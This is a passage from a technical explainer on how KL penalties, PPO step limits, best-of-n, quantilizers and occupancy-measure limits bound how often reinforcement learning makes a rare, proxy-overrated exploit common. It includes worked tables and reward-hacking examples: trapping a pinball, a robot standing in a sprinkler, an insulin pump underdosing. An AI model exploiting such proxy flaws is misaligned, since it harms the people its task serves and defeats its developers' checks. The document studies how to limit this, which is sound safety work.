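| Group target at temperature 5, with one of each answer in the group | 73% |
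| Probabilities proportional to reward | 77% |

The last three targets make C common because they reduce or remove the base policy's preference for ordinary answers. This helps when the rare answer is an original proof, but the same preference is the main protection against rare exploits. α-DPG preserves the preference because its target keeps the base policy's odds among the answers that pass.

### What the KL term actually computes

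An exact KL divergence requires a sum over every possible text, so training code estimates it from texts that the model has just produced. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, study two common estimates. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the base policy divided by its probability under the trained policy. The estimates are

$$K1 = -\log\rho \qquad\qquad K3 = \rho - 1 - \log\rho$$

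Both estimates average to the correct reverse KL, and K3 usually varies less from sample to sample. But training uses the *gradient*, which gives the direction for changing the model's parameters, and an estimate with the right average can still have the wrong gradient.

Changing the parameters affects the average in two ways. It changes the estimate for each text, and it changes how often the model produces that text. If the code treats the estimate as part of the reward, it captures only the second effect. If the code puts the estimate directly into the *loss*, the quantity that training minimizes, it captures only the first. For K1, the first effect averages to zero:

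$$\sum_x q(x)\,\nabla\log q(x) = \nabla\sum_x q(x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

So K1 gives the correct gradient when used in the reward, but in the loss it adds noise and no penalty on average. Shah and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using each combination with β between 0.05 and 1.

| Estimate | Position | Average gradient | Training |
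|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | Resembles a forward KL for each token | Stable |

GRPO popularized K3 in the loss. It was stable, but K1 in the reward gave better results. At β = 0.05, the 7-billion-parameter model scored on average 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions, which were outside its training topic. For the other model, the gains were 16% and 4%.

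The difference matters more for a rare exploit. If each answer is a single token, K3 in the loss has exactly the gradient of KL(π₀‖q), so training pursues expected reward minus β times that divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the best policy for this objective:

$$q(x) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_0(x)}{\Lambda - r(x)}$$

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. In the three-answer question at β = 5, this gives A 50%, B 6% and C 44%. The base policy, the rewards and β are the same as before, but the exploit is about 700 times as common as under the posterior policy. KL(π₀‖q) penalizes the agent for making the base policy's usual answers rarer, and it hardly responds when a rare answer becomes common.

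A developer who relies on the posterior formula but uses K3 in the loss may therefore get far less protection than they would expect from β. The experiments in *A Comedy of Estimators* don't test this, because programs checked the answers and the rewards contained no planted exploit, so a KL penalty had little harm to prevent. Shah and colleagues found that raising β consistently lowered scores in their main experiments, and on a code-reasoning task the best run had no KL term. The penalty did help when the model trained on responses from its older versions, because training on those responses was unstable without it.

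### Which recipes still use a KL term?

Published recipes for reasoning models differ widely in how they treat the KL term. According to Shah and colleagues, DeepSeek followed GRPO in training R1, with the K3 estimator in the loss. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA kept the term but set β to 0.0001. DAPO dropped it, which Shah and colleagues note also saves memory. Kruszewski and colleagues set β to zero by default in their experiments, citing *Understanding R1-Zero-like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and a recipe from Mistral AI as precedents. Prime-RL, a public training library, also appears to have removed its KL term.

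Some recent methods still keep a KL term. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) corrected the term's gradient and updated the reference policy during training. Their method beat DAPO by up to 6 percentage points on competition mathematics. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) trains a model without correct answers, by rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. The model could easily earn this reward by producing the same answer every time. The method keeps a KL penalty on the reasoning but removes it from the final answer. If the model simplified its reasoning to force agreement, and this changed a fixed share of the tokens, the penalty would grow in proportion to the length of the reasoning.

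These recipes are public, and most of the experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters. The companies behind the leading closed models rarely publish such details, so outsiders can't tell whether those models were trained with a KL term, which reference policy it used or how large β was. Arguments about the posterior policy may not apply to those models.

Without a KL term, the base policy still matters as a starting point, because training can only reinforce answers that the model produces. Kruszewski and colleagues compared solutions to one Lean problem from several trained models and found that all were already quite likely under the base model. But rare answers can still appear during training. Their training runs drew 512 responses at each of 200 steps, or 102,400 in total. An exploit that stayed at its base rate of one in 10,000 would appear about ten times, and training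 would make it more likely whenever it scored better than the other responses.

### Limiting each step or the total distance

Jacob Hilton, who cowrote *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, has said that the update rule of *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a common training algorithm, can itself limit how much a policy changes. PPO compares each token's new probability with its probability under the previous version of the model. Once the ratio moves outside a narrow range in the direction that training favors, moving it further does not improve the training objective. GRPO uses the same rule, and developers usually keep it when they drop the KL term.

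This rule limits how far each update can move the policy, but not the total distance from the base policy. Suppose the three answers are single tokens and no probability can change by more than 20% in one update. C's probability could still rise from one in 10,000 to more than half in 47 updates. No update would move the policy more than 0.02 nats from the previous version, but the final policy would be about 4.2 nats from the base policy.

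As with a KL limit per token, small changes compound over a long answer. If every token in a 100-token response becomes 20% more likely, the whole response becomes about 80 million times as likely. The rule also only removes the incentive to change a token's probability further. Updates for other tokens change the same parameters and can still push the probability past the limit.

A developer could turn a strict step limit into a total limit by fixing the number of updates. If each update raises the probability of single-token answer C by at most 20%, then after 20 updates C is at most 38 times as likely as under the base policy, or about 0.4%. The total limit no longer holds if the developer keeps training, as developers often do while test scores are still rising. A KL penalty with the right gradient and a fixed reference policy still measures the distance from the starting point after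 thousands of updates.

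## When does the inference description place a real limit on behaviour?

A developer can rely on a limit only if they can calculate in advance how common a bad output could become, without knowing which output it is or how much reward it receives. Some such limits follow from the formula for the posterior policy. Others hold for any policy close enough to its base policy, whatever method produced it.

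### Outputs the base policy never gives

The posterior policy multiplies each output's base probability by exp(r/β)/Z, so an output with base probability zero keeps probability zero for every finite reward and every temperature β above zero. The KL-regularized objective also excludes such an output, because a policy that ever produces it has an infinite KL divergence from the base policy.

The limit holds only if the base probability is exactly zero. Suppose a developer blocks answer C, but a reworded version of C earns the same reward and has a base probability of one in a trillion. At β = 0.5 the agent gives the reworded version about 0.004% of the time, so the block appears to work, but at β = 0.3 the agent gives it 74% of the time.

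Language models rarely give an output a probability of exactly zero. A developer can create such zeros, for example by withholding a tool or blocking certain tokens. The pessimistic imitator gets them from disagreement between its models. But a block covers only the outputs or tools it lists, and the agent can often cause the same harm in another way.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates a theorem that shows why it matters whether an agent gives an action zero probability. Suppose developers know only that the harm their reward overlooks is small, on average, when people demonstrate a task. If an agent has any chance of taking an action that never appears in the demonstrations, its expected loss can be arbitrarily large, because the demonstrations provide no information about that action.

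### Limiting how much likelier an output can become

A *probability-ratio cap* of k means that π(x) ≤ k·π₀(x) for every output x. If c(x) is a cost that is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] = \sum_x \pi(x)\,c(x) \;\le\; k\sum_x \pi_0(x)\,c(x) = k\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c]$$

If answer C destroys $500 worth of files and no other answer does any damage, the base policy costs 5 cents per answer on average, and a policy with a cap of 10 costs at most 50 cents on average. This limit holds even if nobody knows in advance that C is the costly answer. Only a cap guarantees such a limit for every possible cost, because if some output were more than k times as likely as under the base policy, a cost that fell on that output alone would exceed the limit.

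When the reward has a limited range, there is a limit on how much the posterior policy can raise any output's probability above its value under the base policy. Let R be the highest reward minus the lowest. The posterior multiplies each output's base probability by exp(r/β)/Z, where Z is the base policy's average of exp(r/β). Z is at least as large as the exponential for the lowest reward, so no output's probability can grow by more than a factor of exp(R/β). In the three-answer question, R is 9, so the limit is exp(9/β).

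| β | Cap, exp(9/β) | Most that C's share could be | C's actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.0 | 0.060% | 0.059% |
| 2 | 90 | 0.90% | 0.84% |
| 1 | 8,103 | 81% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 66 million | 100% | 99.98% |

When β is below 0.98, the cap exceeds 10,000 and no longer limits C. A developer who wants a cap of 10 needs a β of at least 3.9 and has to know the range of the reward. This usually requires clipping the reward, because most reward models can output any number, as Mroueh (2024) points out in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*.

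This cap applies to the exact posterior, but it can partly hold even when training is imperfect. Since J(q) = β·log Z − β·KL(q‖π), a trained policy that scores at least as well as the base policy has a KL divergence from the posterior no larger than the base policy's. At β = 5 the base policy's divergence is 0.0022 nats, so the trained policy gives C at most 0.28% of the time. At β = 1 it is 0.58 nats, and the trained policy could give C 92% of the time.

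Best-of-n sampling has a cap that doesn't depend on the reward. An output can win only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n·π₀(x), so k = n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability when no two outputs tie:

$$\pi^{(n)}(x) = F(x)^n - F^-(x)^n$$

F(x) is the chance that one draw scores no higher than x, and F⁻(x) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. For C at n = 1,000, the probability is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5%, just under the cap of 10%. The simpler argument makes no assumption about how the winner is chosen, so it holds even if the selector deliberately picks the worst draw.

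The benefit of more draws levels off, while the cap on how common an exploit can become keeps rising. Beirami and colleagues prove that a best-of-n output beats a base-policy output at most n/(n + 1) of the time, when both are scored with the reward used for selection. Going from 9 draws to 99 raises that maximum from 90% to 99%, but a rare exploit can become up to 11 times as common.

The other route is conditioning on success, which divides the base probability of each successful output by π₀(success), so k = 1/π₀(success). If B and C both count as successes, k is 10, which is why a pass mark kept C's share at 0.1% or less at every temperature. If only C counts as a success, k is 10,000 and C becomes certain. The cap is therefore weakest on tasks the base policy hardly ever completes, which may be the ones where people most want help.

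All these caps limit how many times more likely an outcome can become, so the base rate still matters. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, note that even a one-in-a-million failure is a serious risk for a model that answers billions of queries. Such a failure happens about 1,000 times in a billion queries, and a cap of 10 would allow it to happen about 10,000 times.

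Their method lowers the base rate itself. It trains a second model to sample from a distribution proportional to p(x)·exp(−r(x)/β), where p is the model in training. Because the sign of the reward is reversed, this distribution gives more weight to low-scoring outputs, and training then makes those outputs less likely. In a test with a small model that added at most two tokens to "This man is a", standard reinforcement learning soon made little further progress in reducing offensive words because it hardly ever sampled them. The new method kept reducing them, and average reward barely fell. It wouldn't help with answer C, though, because it searches for low scores and C has the highest score.

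### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent called a *quantilizer*. It ranks the base policy's actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. This caps the probability ratio, so no action can be more than 1/q times as likely as under the base policy. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most ten times as much harm, on average, as the base policy.

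| q | Cap | A | B | C | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 80% | 20% | 0.02% | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.99 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0% | 99% | 1% | 1.88 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% | −10 |

At q = 0.1, the quantilizer is the same as the base policy conditioned on giving B or C, and it does better than best-of-n for any n. A quantilizer earns the most proxy reward of any policy with the same cap because it gives the best outputs as much probability as the cap allows. With a cap of 6.0, the same as the posterior policy's at β = 5, it earns 1.61 points per answer instead of 1.12 and gives C about as rarely. A developer who wants only a cap would therefore lose proxy reward by using exponential weighting instead of a quantilizer.

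A developer can build a quantilizer by sampling. Suppose the agent draws 1,000 outputs and picks one at random from the best 100. Each draw has at most a 1% chance of being picked, so no output's probability exceeds 1,000 × π₀(x) × 1%, or ten times its base probability. This agent outputs C 0.1% of the time, while an agent that picks the single best of the same 1,000 draws outputs C 9.5% of the time.

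The cap also covers indirect routes. An agent that only has to reach a good-enough score might do so by building a maximizer. If the base policy builds one once in a million tries, a 0.1-quantilizer does so at most once in 100,000.

Carey spells out what the guarantee assumes. Write true value as the proxy reward plus a correction that the designers don't know. If the correction is never positive and averages −m under the base policy, then

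$$\mathbb{E}_Q[v] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_Q[r] - \frac{m}{q}$$

where Q is the quantilizer. In the three-answer question the correction is −20 for C and zero otherwise, so m is 0.002. At q = 0.1 the guarantee is 2.008 − 0.02 = 1.988, which is exactly what the quantilizer achieves.

The guarantee fails if the proxy can also underrate actions. Suppose half of all ordinary actions are 100 points better than the proxy indicates and the other half are 100 points worse. The corrections average zero, so the base policy looks harmless, but a 0.5-quantilizer that happens to pick the worse half loses 100 points every time. MIRI lists this as a known weakness, and Carey proves that when corrections can be large in both directions, only copying the demonstrations has any guarantee.

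Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with misleading rewards. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but earned its proxy reward by leaning forward. In another, a car had to reach a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right. The third was a pinball game where a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the proxy in all three, and quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation, the most selective quantilizer did much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games. The pinball result is awkward for the theory because the guarantee applied only in that game. However, a trained quantilizer only approximates the ideal one, and the data were limited, since the top tenth of the 380 recorded pinball games is 38 games.

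Repeated decisions also weaken the limit, because a cap of k on each of T decisions allows the whole sequence to become kᵀ times as likely. For example, if an agent buys or sells a share every minute and its base policy does each half the time, a cap of 2 per decision would let it follow any sequence of trades with certainty, including one that is harmful only as a whole. If each decision instead does its own separate harm, the total harm grows by at most a factor of k. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses an assumption of this kind to extend quantilizers to multi-step tasks. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the policy, so quantilizing isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

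### What a KL budget allows

Many developers don't have a cap but can estimate the total KL divergence from the base policy. Suppose it is at most D nats, and consider a bad event with probability ε under the base policy and p under the new one. Sorting all outputs into "bad event" and "everything else" can't increase the divergence, so

$$p\log\frac{p}{\varepsilon} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon} \;\le\; D$$

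On the left, p·log p + (1−p)·log(1−p) is at least −log 2, and −(1−p)·log(1−ε) is never negative. This leaves

$$p \;\le\; \frac{D + \log 2}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$$

*Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) uses the same steps. For a one-in-a-million event, the results are:

| KL budget D | Simple formula | Solving the inequality exactly | With a cap of exp(D) instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.1% | 0.16% | 0.0001% |
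| 1 | 12% | 9.5% | 0.0003% |
| 10 | 77% | 76% | 2.2% |

The simple formula gives a poor bound for small budgets, because its log 2 term keeps the bound above 5% even when D is zero. Under the exact limit, a budget of 0.01 nats still allows the event to become about 1,600 times as common. To keep the event's probability below 1%, a developer has to hold the total divergence under about 0.08 nats.

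Any policy with a cap of exp(D) also has a KL divergence of at most D, so the cap is the stricter condition. The difference is large for very rare events. The 100-bit plan that illustrated Cohen and colleagues' theorem has a base probability of about one in 10³⁰. A cap of 1,000 keeps its probability below one in 10²⁷, while the corresponding KL budget of 6.9 nats allows a probability of about 10%.

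Whether an agent uses its budget this way depends on the reward and the method. At β = 1, the posterior policy is 3.13 nats from the base policy, so the simple formula limits C to at most 41.5% of outputs, and C's actual share is 40.9%. Best-of-n is less prone to this. At n = 1,000, it is 2.65 nats from the base policy and produces C 9.5% of the time, whereas a posterior policy at the same distance produces it about 35% of the time. (Many papers calculate best-of-n's divergence as log n − (n−1)/n, which gives 5.9 nats here, but Beirami and colleagues show that this formula is only an upper bound.) *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, in a simplified model of text, that best-of-n comes close to the best policy for a given KL budget as outputs get longer. But the proof concerns typical outputs, and the paper only conjectures that the match extends to atypical ones, such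 as rare exploits.

For costs that vary in size, we can reuse the result that no policy scores above β·log Z on the KL-regularized objective. Putting the cost c in place of the reward, and η in place of 1/β, gives the *Donsker–Varadhan inequality*:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] \;\le\; \frac{D + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\eta c}]}{\eta} \quad \text{for every } \eta > 0$$

*TeamTR* (2026), a paper on training teams of language models, derives it in essentially the same way. If the cost has mean μ under the base policy and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best choice of η gives

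$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] \;\le\; \mu + \sigma\sqrt{2D}$$

Suppose a support chatbot wastes 5 minutes of a customer's time on average, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. A policy within 2 nats of it wastes at most 9 minutes on average, and one within 8 nats at most 13. Mroueh applies the inequality to the reward and concludes that even a better training algorithm could not exceed the bound. The KL budget therefore limits improvement in the same way that it limits harm.

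The Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives a loose bound when costs are rare. If C costs 20 points and the other answers cost nothing, the posterior policy at β = 5 has an average cost of 0.0118. The cap bounds this average at 0.0121, while Donsker–Varadhan, given only that costs lie between 0 and 20, bounds it at 0.72. It gives no bound for heavy-tailed costs, as Kwa and colleagues' results imply. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* recovers a bound for many such cases by replacing the logarithm in the KL divergence with a higher power of the logarithm, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily.

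### Limiting the states an agent visits

A KL limit per action, like one per token, has the weakness that small changes add up. Suppose the base policy steps left or right with equal probability, and the agent steps right 55% of the time. The KL divergence is only 0.005 nats per step. But after 1,000 steps, the agent is on average 100 places to the right of where it started, and fewer than one in 1,000 runs of the base policy end that far to the right.

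*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes limiting the *occupancy measure* instead, which is the share of time the agent spends taking each action in each state, with earlier steps counting for more. Its example is a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward puts too much weight on the price of insulin. The agent learns to give slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step. Each dose looks normal, but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. This barely counts against a limit on actions, but it does count against a limit on the resulting glucose levels.

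They also replace the KL divergence with the *chi-squared divergence*,

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)} - 1\right]$$

which averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm. An output that becomes 1,000 times as likely counts as 999 here but only 6.9 in the KL divergence. With a chi-squared limit of 1, a one-in-a-million event can happen at most about 0.1% of the time, compared with 9.5% for a KL limit of 1 nat.

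Their main theorem assumes that proxy reward and true reward have a positive correlation, ρ, over what the base policy does. Measure both in standard deviations from their base-policy averages. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus √(1−ρ²) times an error that has a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with the true reward. A change of policy can shift the average of such an error by at most √χ². So if the proxy improves by Δ_proxy standard deviations,

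$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

where χ² compares the two occupancy measures. When the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have improved.

In the three-answer question the correlation is 0.80, even though C's score is so wrong. At β = 5 the posterior policy's χ² is 0.0066, and the theorem guarantees that true value rises by at least 0.011 points; it rises by 0.014. At β = 2, χ² is 0.72, and the theorem allows a fall of up to 0.040; the actual fall is 0.038. In this example, the theorem's lower bound on the change in true value is positive at the safe temperature and negative at the unsafe one, and it is close to exact at both.

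However, a developer has to supply ρ, and one who estimates it from 1,000 base-policy answers will probably see no C. In that sample, the proxy and the true value agree perfectly, so ρ appears to be 1 and the error term vanishes. The theorem would then seem to guarantee that every gain in proxy reward is a gain in true value.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five environments, including the insulin pump. The other four were a traffic simulator in which blocking an on-ramp raises average speed, a pandemic simulator whose proxy leaves out political downsides, a language model with a learned reward, and a small grid where a robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. The table shows the median true reward over five runs for the best-performing version of each type of limit.

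| Environment | Base policy | Proxy with no limit | Limit on actions | Limit on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as actions | not tested |
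| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Occupancy limits beat action limits in all four environments where the two differ. With the insulin pump, occupancy limits recovered most of the improvement available from training on the true reward, while action limits recovered none of it. For a language model that writes one response, the two limits are the same. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ as developers train models on long conversations and tool use.

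The results are less clear about which divergence works best. Chi-squared usually did as well as KL or better, but KL did best in the pandemic simulator. For the language model, chi-squared's lead of 0.13 points was smaller than the variation between runs with KL. The results also depend on what the limit covers. In the traffic experiment, a chi-squared limit on states but not actions barely improved on the base policy.

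The table overstates how well every method would do in practice, because it uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer with only a proxy couldn't identify. Occupancy limits did seem to work across a wider range of strengths, but they are harder to apply. The agent's occupancy measure has no simple formula, so a second network has to estimate it by learning to tell the agent's behavior from the base policy's. The theorem's guarantee therefore holds only as far as that estimate is accurate.

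### Which limits depend on inference?

The caps exp(R/β) and 1/π₀(success) come from the inference formula, and they apply to a system only if it closely matches the formula's posterior. The formula also gives zero probability to anything the base policy gives zero probability, but so do the base policy itself and any policy with a finite KL divergence from it. Best-of-n and quantilizers get their caps from how they select outputs. If a policy satisfies a cap, a KL budget or a chi-squared limit, the corresponding inequality limits its harm, even if a developer trained it as an ordinary reward maximizer with a constraint.

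| Condition | Guarantee | Assumption | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base probability of zero | The output never appears | The zero is exact and rewards are finite | Another output does the same harm |
| Reward range R at temperature β | Non-negative costs grow by at most exp(R/β) | The agent matches its posterior | The temperature is low or the reward has no bounds |
| Best of n draws | Costs grow by at most n | All draws come from the base policy | n is large compared with 1/ε |
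| Conditioning on success | Costs grow by at most 1/π₀(success) | The agent keeps the base policy's odds among successes | Success is rare |
| Quantilizer | Costs grow by at most 1/q | The proxy overrates outputs but doesn't underrate them | Harm depends on a combination of many decisions |
| Total KL divergence of at most D | An event's probability is at most (D + log 2)/log(1/ε) | D covers the whole output or task | Rare events can still become common at moderate D |
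| The same, for a cost of varying size | Average cost is at most μ + σ√(2D) | The cost is light-tailed under the base policy | The cost is heavy-tailed |
| Chi-squared limit on occupancy | True reward improves if the proxy gain exceeds the error term | The correlation ρ is positive and known | The sample used to estimate ρ misses the exploit |
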